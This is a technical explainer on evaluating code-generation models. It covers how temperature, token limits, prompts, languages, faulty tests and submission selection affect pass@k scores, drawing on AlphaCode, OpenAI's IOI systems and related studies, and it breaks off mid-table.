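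*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) measured this effect in models that fill in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. For one of them, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, pass@1 and pass@5 were both 45.7% at the lowest temperature. As the temperature rose, pass@5 increased to 59.6% while pass@1 fell to 40.2%. At the highest temperature tested, pass@5 fell to 13.7% and pass@1 to 4.3%.

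The best temperature also depends on the model. In Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues' *Multi-LCB* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced DeepSeek-R1-0528's average pass@5 from 77.5% to 71.5% but increased that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 51.5% to 53.5%. Running every model at the same temperature therefore favours some of them.

Coding agents, which work in many steps and run commands, may not show the usual effects of temperature. *Devstral* (2025) tested an agent at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and found a pass@1 of about 43% at each. Extra attempts tended to help more at the lower temperatures. One likely reason is that an agent makes so many choices in a row that its runs diverge even when each choice is nearly deterministic.

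### Token limits

Reasoning models write out long working before their answer, and evaluators have to limit how much they write. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 runs and had a pass@1 of 66.8%. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens increased its pass@1 to 70.0%. GPT-5.6-Luna never reached the limit and scored 70.4%, so the 128,000-token limit accounted for most of the initial gap between the two models.

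A pass rate also depends on how unfinished runs are scored. *GVS5H* counted a run that reached the limit as an automatic failure only if it had produced no valid code by then, and at least 115 of the 150 runs that reached the limit contained some code. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It treats a run as having no answer if the model hasn't marked the end of its reasoning within 32,000 tokens, even if the reasoning contains a complete program.

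The effect of a token limit on pass@k depends on which runs hit the limit. If a model would solve a problem 60% of the time but the limit cuts off 30% of its runs at random, its pass rate drops to 42%, and ten attempts will still almost certainly include a success. But if every correct solution needs more tokens than the limit allows, more attempts don't help.

### Prompts

In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 83 ICPC-style problems, with one attempt each. They asked each model for a program directly, then asked it to explain its algorithm in writing before writing the program. Explaining first made no difference on average, but it changed individual models' pass@1 by between −9.6 and +16.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 41.0% to 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.9% to 45.8%, so which of the two scored higher depended on the prompt.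 At this sample size, a single score has a standard error of about 5 points, so some of these changes must be noise, though DeepSeek-R1's gain of 14 problems is harder to explain that way.

A generation method can also raise pass@k while lowering pass@1. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) has the model write a comment stating its intention before each piece of code, and samples the comments at a higher temperature than the code. On 182 recent contest problems, this solved 5 more problems than ordinary sampling within five attempts and 7 more within ten, but pass@1 was slightly lower. The gains are small for a test of that size, though one would expect more varied samples to raise pass@k.

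The format of a prompt can change accuracy by as much as 76 points, according to an earlier finding cited by Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. That is an extreme case, but it supports their advice to publish the exact prompts and settings along with a score.

### Programming languages

Ivanova and colleagues took problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new contest problems, and asked 24 models to solve them in 12 languages. The problems and hidden tests were the same in every language. These are some of the pass@1 scores at a temperature of 0.2, averaged over ten runs:

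| Model | Python | C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 74.0% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% |

The Qwen model is ahead of GPT-OSS in Python but 23 points behind it in Rust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron almost never succeeds in Rust, and even with ten attempts its pass rate is only 18.3%, compared with 84.0% in Python. Since the problems are identical, most of this difference must come from writing the language or following its input and output conventions, rather than from finding an algorithm.

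Ivanova and colleagues found that Python had the highest average score across all 24 models, but Hadhoud and colleagues found that Python generally did worse than C++. Time limits may explain part of this difference, because Python programs run much more slowly than C++ programs. Ivanova and colleagues allowed six seconds per test in every language, whereas Hadhoud and colleagues used contest-style judging with each problem's own limits.

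Small differences in setup together change the pass rate even when the model, problems and language stay the same. Ivanova and colleagues compared their Python scores with previously published ones and found an average difference of about 3 points, with the largest gaps above 8. They say the order of the models stayed consistent, but in their table Qwen3-235B-A22B moves from seventh to fifth among the eight models tested on the newest problems.

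### Wrong programs that pass

All of this takes the tests' verdicts as correct. Suppose instead that a wrong program passes with probability f and a correct one fails with probability r. If the model's true chance of writing a correct program is p, the pass rate that the evaluator sees is

$$q=p(1-r)+(1-p)f$$

Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but 1% of its wrong solutions pass the tests. These false positives add only one percentage point to pass@1 on that problem. But the chance of at least one false positive in k samples is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 9.6% for ten samples and 63% for a hundred. With a thousand samples, the model is almost certain to get credit for the problem. Weak tests therefore distort pass@k much more than pass@1, and the distortion grows with k.

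Researchers soon found that wrong programs could pass HumanEval because it had only a handful of tests per problem. In 2023, EvalPlus added many more tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems, mostly by altering existing inputs according to their data types. Contest problems need a different approach, because a randomly altered input often breaks the rules in the problem statement.

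Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, checked four public collections of contest tests on 2,000 problems. They ran human submissions that were already known to be right or wrong and counted the errors. Half the problems had a single correct output for each input, and the other half needed a special judge, a program that checks each answer by its own rules:

| Test collection | Wrong programs accepted: single output | Wrong programs accepted: special judge | Correct programs rejected: single output | Correct programs rejected: special judge |
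|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 24.6% | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| CodeContests++ (Shi and colleagues) | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

The last row comes from adding tests that an AI agent wrote to break wrong programs that the older tests had accepted. The low error rate is therefore partly a result of how Shi and colleagues built the collection, and it might be higher for new programs with other mistakes.

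The stronger tests reduced pass@1 by 1.7 to 3.5 points for all five model settings tested. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. If the stronger tests rejected only wrong programs, between 5% and 9% of each model's wrong programs had been passing the original tests.

Shi and colleagues also report a tiny change in the ranking. Gemini-3.0-Flash led GPT-5-Mini by 0.2 points on the old tests and trailed it by 0.2 points on the new ones. Neither gap is large enough to rank the two models. In this experiment, the old tests somewhat overstated every model's ability but had little effect on their order.

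Shi and colleagues didn't report how pass@100 changed, and we can't calculate it from these averages because it depends on how the false positives are distributed across problems. If 5% of the wrong programs for each problem pass its tests, a hundred samples will almost always include a false positive. If instead one problem in twenty has tests that accept anything and the other problems have perfect tests, false positives can affect only that one problem, regardless of the number of samples.

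Official contest tests are better than these public collections, but they also miss mistakes. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted on 106 problems. A coding agent wrote new test inputs using only the problem statement and one correct solution. Eight accepted solutions determined the expected outputs, and a separate program checked that each input followed the rules of the problem. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those accepted, and five agents together found 906, or 4.4%. These counts exclude programs that were merely too slow, so the real number of wrong programs is probably higher.

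These percentages are shares of accepted programs that were wrong, so they aren't comparable with the table above, which gives the shares of wrong programs that were accepted. AtCoder's tests were still the best single set in the study, catching 93.6% of a large group of known wrong programs, slightly more than any of the agents' test sets.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes two accepted programs from the USA Computing Olympiad that show what official tests miss. One compares every pair within each group of identical players. If all 200,000 players are identical, it takes 40 billion steps and runs out of time, but the official tests did not include that case. The other marks "no value yet" with a number that can also be a real value in the problem.

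More tests catch more of these mistakes. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of test cases grew. But the number of tests alone is a poor measure of their quality, since a thousand similar inputs can miss the one case that exposes a bug. *CodeContests+* (2025) and *AetherCode* (2025) therefore judge test suites by how well they separate known correct programs from known wrong ones. *AetherCode*'s tests correctly classify every program collected for it, though they could still miss a model's error if none of those programs contains it.

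### Correct programs that fail

Tests reject correct programs mainly when an expected output is wrong, an input breaks the problem's rules, or the judge accepts only one of several valid answers. A single bad test is enough to fail a correct program, because a program has to pass all of them.

Wrong expected outputs are a particular risk when nobody has a trusted solution. In *X-Coder* (2026), a model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the most common output for each test became the expected one. On 500 problems with known answers, this method gave the wrong output for 5.27% of the tests. If these errors were independent, about two thirds of problems with 20 tests would have at least one bad test. The errors probably cluster on problems the model misunderstood, so fewer problems would be affected, but each might have many bad tests.

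A correct program can crash or print nonsense when given an illegal input, and such inputs are common in some collections. Shi and colleagues found that only 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests met the constraints in the problem statements. They removed the rest before measuring the error rates in the table, so the original collection may reject more correct programs than the table suggests.

A simple judge compares each output with one stored answer, so it can reject correct programs when a problem has several valid answers. If a problem asks for any shortest route, a program that finds a different shortest route from the stored one fails. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves out every problem that needs a special judge, and LiveCodeBench excludes problems with multiple valid answers. This avoids the error, but the resulting score doesn't measure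 performance on such problems.

If 5% of the problems have a wrong expected output, a model that always writes correct programs scores 95% however many attempts it gets. If a correct program instead fails at random, for example because a busy computer makes it time out once in ten runs, another attempt will usually pass. Test errors can push pass@1 and pass@100 in opposite directions, because wrong expected outputs lower pass@1 while incorrect programs that occasionally pass raise pass@100.

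Evaluators can check their own judge against an official one. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI ran the complete Codeforces tests on its own system. For the hardest problems, it also submitted solutions to Codeforces to confirm that the verdicts matched.

Audits can also wrongly flag accepted programs. Xie and colleagues' first agent initially flagged 729 accepted programs as wrong. For 125 of them, a larger group of accepted solutions matched the flagged program rather than the eight reference solutions, and 123 of those came from a single problem. Across all five agents, the checks also excluded 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 that turned out to be wrong.

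## Finding a solution once and finding it reliably

Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, had a pass@1 of 0.02% on the contest problems in CodeContests. When Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let it try each problem 10,000 times, it solved 7.1% of them. The higher figure means that the same model could write correct programs for some problems that it would almost never solve in a single attempt.

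### How coverage grows

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, it often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from 100 samples to 1,000 added about as much as going from 10 to 100. The models, from 2024, are long out of date, but the shape of the curve still needs explaining, because the chance of solving any single problem doesn't rise this way.

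For a problem with p = 0.01, the chance that every sample fails halves with each 69 extra samples, so it soon becomes negligible. The slow rise comes from averaging over problems with very different values of p. Here are four made-up problems, each ten times harder than the one before:

| Samples (k) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Average (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
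| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 9.5% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 90.8% |

The chance of solving a problem at least once in k samples rises from near 0 to near 1 when k is around 1/p, where p is the chance that a single sample solves it. Because this rise happens at a different k for each of the four problems, their average keeps increasing by 16 to 25 points with every tenfold increase in k.

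*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves this as a theorem. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the share still unsolved after k samples shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) for large k. When α is small, many problems are very hard and the unsolved share falls slowly. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples. That is twice as many when α = 1 and 16 times as many when α = 0.25.

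Coverage can also stop rising. If a model has no chance of solving 20% of the problems, its pass@k can never exceed 80%. In practice, it is hard to tell "never" from "very rarely". *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. A model with a 0.0003 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail 10,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. Some of the failures may come from faulty tests.

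### Predicting large k from few samples

Few evaluators can draw 10,000 samples per problem, so they extrapolate from fewer. A common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* criticises this because the estimates for different k come from the same samples and have different variances, and because the line can predict pass rates above 100%. It instead assumes that the p_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the number of successes on each problem. It also draws most of the samples for the problems with the fewest successes, since these determine pass@k at large k. On CodeContests and MATH, a set of mathematics problems, its forecasts were closer than those of the older methods to the results from 10,000 real samples per problem.

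The forecast still depends on the assumed distribution, and a small number of samples per problem can't confirm it. If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each problem is sampled three times, the expected shares of problems with zero, one, two and three successes are a quarter each. The expected shares are the same if half the problems have p = 0.211 and the other half have p = 0.789. But after 20 samples per problem, the expected unsolved share is 4.8% with the even spread and 0.4% with the two-value split. Adding more problems with three samples each wouldn't help distinguish the two distributions, because their expected counts would still be identical.

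Singh and Singh prove that this problem is general. Whenever k is larger than the number of samples per problem, the success counts are normally consistent with a range of values for pass@k. They then used Brown and colleagues' data to test how narrowly 16 samples per problem could pin down pass@1,000. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate compatible with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. Where a model solves nearly every problem, even a huge ratio between failure rates can mean a small difference in pass@k.

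A single hard problem can make a forecast badly wrong. On one set of 127 school mathematics problems, the model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20%. The beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. A predicted pass@1,000 is therefore much weaker evidence than a measured one, and a report should label it as a forecast.

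### When two models' curves cross

A model can lead at k = 1 and trail at large k. Suppose model A always solves 60% of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 5% chance on each of 90% of the problems and no chance on the others:

| Samples (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 36.1% |
| 22 | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 89.5% |

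A is the better choice for someone who wants one program, but B is better for someone who can run 100 attempts and recognise a correct one. No single value of k gives the right ranking for both users, so calling the winner at one value the more capable model is misleading. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at several values from 1 to 256.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

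Crossing pass@k curves became central to a dispute in 2025 over *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this method, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the results. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This greatly improves pass@1 on mathematics and programming problems, and many researchers believed that it taught models new ways to reason.

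Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this belief in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after such training, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. On mathematics benchmarks, they drew 128 samples per problem, or 1,024 for some of the harder sets. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128.

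For code, the researchers tested two trained models, CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B and DeepCoder-14B, on 279 recent LiveCodeBench problems. They also tested the smaller one on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The curves followed the same pattern. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the smaller model and its starting model solved 19 of the same problems. The starting model also solved four that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved one that the starting model missed.

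Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. The usual training method, GRPO, suggests how this could happen. It gives each attempt a score of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts, a problem with p = 0.001 produces at least one success only 0.8% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the model can already solve fairly often. The training also makes the model's output less varied, which hurts at large k. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to restore the variety,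 it still trailed at large k, so lost variety can't be the whole explanation.

Their conclusion is stronger than some of their own numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six methods, and these are some of the results on 821 competition mathematics problems held out from training and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Model | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
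|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |

On MATH500, all six methods gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the original model. On the competition problems, three of the six did, by at most 0.6 points, or five problems. These differences are too small to show that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but they don't show that the range shrank either. The clearest loss came from longer GRPO training. After 450 steps, pass@256 was 5.2 points below the original model's.

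### Lucky guesses

Critics also argued that pass@k at large k is the wrong way to measure reasoning. If a question has only 30 plausible answers, 100 random guesses will include the right one 97% of the time. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, found a real case in a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, where an untrained Qwen model reached a pass@k of 100% after about 8,000 attempts.

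Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude correct answers reached by guessing. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if the final answer is correct and another language model judges the written working to be correct. On mathematics problems, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on this measure than its original version at every k up to 1,024. This is a serious reply, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. The measure also rejects incomplete working, so it may penalise the original model for terse explanations as well as for guesses.

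Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the working by hand for the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with correct working in at least one sample. The trained model also solved 25, with correct working for 23. Guessing can't explain much of that result, although it may matter more on other benchmarks.

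The guessing objection is weaker still for code, because a program has to give the right output for every test. That is very hard to do by chance, although weak tests let some wrong programs through. A trained model that stays ahead on code at large k is better evidence against Yue and colleagues. Wen and colleagues cite one from another group, which kept its lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. So the curves cross for only some training runs.

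Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "ability". Almost any model gives every possible program some tiny probability, so with unlimited samples it would eventually solve everything. Saying that a model "could already" solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Measured at 256 attempts, GRPO added almost nothing in the table above and eventually took some ability away, but measured at one attempt, it nearly tripled the model's success rate on the competition problems. For most users, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 makes a useless tool useful, even though it may not create a solution that was impossible before.

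Training can also improve results at large k. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model (*distillation*) outperformed its original version at every k tested. Their experiments covered models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

### Requiring more than one success

Pass@k gives the same credit for one success in k attempts as for k successes. A stricter measure requires all k samples to be correct, which happens with probability p^k. Between these extremes, one can require at least m correct samples out of k:

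$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ of } k)=\sum_{j=m}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

With m = 1 this is the usual pass@k, and with m = k it is p^k. For five samples, the three measures can give very different pictures of the same model:

| Success rate (p) | At least 1 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

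A model that solves a problem half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 3% chance of solving it all five times. Even with a 90% success rate, it would fail at least once in five attempts 41% of the time.

The method for estimating pass@k from n samples also works for p^k. If c of the n samples are correct, the fraction of subsets of size k that contain only correct programs, C(c, k)/C(n, k), is an unbiased estimate. Raising the observed pass rate to the power k is again biased, but this time upwards. With p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, the true chance that both samples are correct is 0.25, but this shortcut gives 0.375 on average.

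If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 0.50 on both "any of five" and "all of five". If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it scores 0.97 and 0.03. The gap between the two scores shows how much the model's results vary between attempts at the same problem.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, applied the m-of-k measure to a model trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. With ten samples per problem, the model's score dropped sharply as they raised the requirement from two correct programs to five and then ten. Some drop is inevitable, because ten successes always include at least five, but its size shows how many of the "solved" problems the model solves only occasionally.

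Dragoi and colleagues propose fixing a required success rate instead of a number of attempts. Their Cover@τ is the share of problems that the model solves with probability at least τ on each attempt. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 1 every threshold has equal weight, but for k = 100, more than 99% of the weight lies below τ = 0.05. Pass@100 therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model solves a problem at least a few per cent of the time, and hardly at all on whether its success rate is 10% or 100%.

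On one group of mathematics tasks, one study found that a model trained with GRPO solved 22.7% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 20.3% for a model trained with a related method, GSPO. When the required success rate was 80%, the GSPO model solved more of the problems, 15.4% compared with 12.0% for the GRPO model. Their pass@1 scores were almost equal, at 17.9% for GRPO and 18.0% for GSPO.

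### Choosing a measure for the job

If a code editor offers a programmer one suggestion, the right measure is pass@1 at the temperature the editor uses. If it offers three, pass@3 gives the chance that at least one is correct, but the programmer still has to read them and identify a correct one.

Pass@k is the right measure for a search that has a perfect checker, if k is set to the number of attempts the user can run. Formal mathematics comes close to this case, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. A model that finds one valid proof in 1,000 attempts has still proved the theorem, and the 999 failures waste only time and money.

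As Jiang and colleagues point out, an engineer normally runs a coding agent once on a task and needs it to work, so pass@1 fits that case. If the agent has to complete a similar task every night for a month with nobody checking, the all-of-k measure fits better. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 74% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per run.

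The m-of-k measure suits systems that accept an answer only when several attempts agree. With five attempts and a majority rule, a success rate of 0.9 becomes 0.99, but a rate of 0.2 becomes 0.06. In practice, a correct answer can win with fewer than three votes if the wrong answers differ from each other.

### Recognising the correct program

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct sample. Brown and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then chose one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a reward model (a separate model trained to score answers). Over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

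Majority voting fails on problems that are solved only after thousands of samples, because it picks the most common answer and correct answers to these problems are rare.

Programs are easier to check because a computer can run them against tests, but those tests have to exist. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite for about $11, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. That comparison counts a bug as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests. A developer with a new bug often has no test for the fix, and would have to write one or compare the five attempts by hand.

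Even a good checker can fail on the hardest problems. Suppose it accepts every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones, and the system keeps sampling until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted program is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+0.01(1-p)}$$

For a problem with p = 0.5, an accepted program has a 99% chance of being correct. For one with p = 0.001, the chance is only 9%, because the checker accepts about ten wrong programs for every correct one. Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept something, but it doesn't change that 9%.

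## Fixed submission budgets

IOI contestants may submit at most 50 programs per task, while an AI system can write thousands. The number of programs a system may send to the official judge for one problem is its *submission budget*. To interpret a score earned under such a budget, we need to know how many programs the system generated, how many it submitted, and how many verdicts it could use to guide later submissions.

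Pass@k needs only one number, k, because the judge tests every sample and the system does not use the results. If a system generates 10,000 programs, submits 50 and revises its code after each verdict, neither pass@50 nor pass@10,000 describes what it did.

### AlphaCode's ten submissions

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced n@k, the share of problems a system solves when it generates k programs and submits n of them. To choose its submissions, the system could use only what a contestant would know, such as the example tests in the problem statement. If it submits all k programs, the result is k@k, which is the same as pass@k. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit on n@k for any method of choosing submissions.

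AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest system, usually submitted ten programs per problem. It first ran every sample on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the samples but could still leave thousands. A second model then wrote extra test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. Programs that behave identically will probably get the same verdict, so submitting two of them is usually a waste. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, on the theory that correct programs give the same outputs while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

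The largest AlphaCode model, with 41 billion parameters, solved these shares of the validation problems with ten submissions each:

| Programs generated per problem | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Generating a thousand times as many programs nearly doubled the score, although the number of submissions stayed the same. At the bottom of the table, grouping raised the score as much as generating ten times as many programs. It helped less on the separate test problems, where it added 0.8 to 2.2 points.

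Li and colleagues also tried removing the limit of ten submissions in Codeforces contests. AlphaCode then made an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the limit. Its average position improved from the top 54.3% of participants to the top 48.8%, even after penalties for wrong submissions.

### What selection can add

Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Among 10,000 samples there will be about ten correct programs, and the chance of having none is less than 0.01%. But if the system submits 50 of the samples at random, the chance that at least one is correct is only

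$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 0.05$$

Now suppose a filter keeps the ten correct programs and discards all but 240 of the wrong ones. About 4% of the remaining programs are correct. If each of the 50 submissions has a 4% chance, the system succeeds with probability

$$1-0.96^{50}\approx 0.87$$

The model and its 10,000 programs are the same in both cases, so the whole increase from 5% to 87% comes from selection.

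This calculation treats the submissions as independent, but selected programs often aren't. If the 250 remaining programs fell into 25 groups, with every program in a group behaving identically, and one group contained the correct programs, submitting one program from each group would guarantee a correct submission within 25 attempts. If the filter instead let through mostly programs that shared one wrong approach, all 50 submissions might fail for the same reason.

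### o1-ioi at the 2024 IOI

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI with the organisers' permission, under the same limits on time and submissions as the human contestants. The system used a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains how the system chose what to submit.

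OpenAI treated every subtask as a separate problem because the IOI keeps a contestant's best result on each subtask. It made a copy of the problem statement for each one, removed the information about the other subtasks, and sampled programs from the model for each copy.

The system then clustered the programs by their outputs. The model wrote generators for random test inputs and validators to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. The system ran the programs on 256 valid inputs and put two in the same cluster only if their outputs matched on every input.

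To rank the clusters, the system scored each program using a learned scoring function, the program's errors on the generated inputs and any failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission the system had made from it, so after a failed submission the system was more likely to try a different cluster. OpenAI set the weights by simulating the whole process on problems from earlier IOIs.

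The system cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster each time. It stopped submitting programs for a subtask once it had solved it. If a harder subtask included all the inputs of a solved one, the system dropped any candidate for the harder subtask whose outputs differed from those of the easier subtask's solution. The verdicts therefore affected which programs it submitted later, but the model didn't write new programs in response to them.

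OpenAI reports three scores for o1-ioi:

| Submissions allowed per problem | Selection | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random | 156 (average) |
| 50 | Clustering and ranking | 213 |
| 10,000 | None | 362.14 |

During the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. The gold cut-off was about 360. The model's other score, 362.14, is a *Score@k*, the number of IOI points obtained by keeping the best result on each subtask over k samples. The model had therefore written programs worth a gold-level total, but the contest's rules would not have allowed it to earn that total by this method.

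Selection added 57 points to the random score. Submitting 10,000 programs added 206, so selection achieved a little over a quarter of that gain.

That fraction depends on how many programs o1-ioi generated, which OpenAI reports inconsistently. In its description of the method and its later comparison with o3, OpenAI gives the number as 10,000 per subtask, but in its account of the contest it gives 10,000 per problem. If the number is per subtask, a problem with five subtasks had 50,000 candidates, and 10,000 submissions would have covered only a fifth of them. Submitting every candidate might then have scored more than 362.14, and the selected submissions would have earned a smaller fraction of the points the candidates could have earned.

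### o3 on the same problems

OpenAI later tested o3, a successor to o1, on the 2024 problems. OpenAI ran the test after the contest, but o3's training data ended before the contest. OpenAI gave o3 the whole problem statement instead of one subtask at a time and sampled 1,024 programs per problem. It submitted the 50 for which the model had used the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, well above the gold cut-off.

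The selection rule for o3 was much simpler than o1-ioi's, partly because o3 did some of the checking itself. It could run code before answering, and OpenAI found that it often wrote a slow brute-force program to check the outputs of a faster one. It could then catch mistakes before a program became one of the 1,024 candidates.

OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning made the hand-built selection system unnecessary. The higher score supports this, but the model and the selection method changed together. Without a score for 50 random o3 programs, we can't tell how much choosing the longest computations contributed to it.

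OpenAI's Codeforces results give a better view of selection, because they list the number of correct programs for each problem. OpenAI sampled 1,162 programs from o3 per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions. For 13 problems, between one and 14 of the programs were correct. The ranked submissions solved seven of these problems, whereas ten random submissions per problem would have solved about 0.7 on average. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the first submission was one of them. On another, seven programs were correct, but all ten submissions failed.

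### Ranking programs by tournament

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of selecting programs from the same pool. They generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and submitted at most 50 per problem.

Their own method, GenCluster, groups programs by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, much as o1-ioi did. It then ranks the clusters by their wins in a tournament where each cluster plays ten games against random opponents. In each game, the model compares one program from each cluster and picks the better one. GenCluster uses the judge's verdicts only to skip subtasks it has already solved.

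| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
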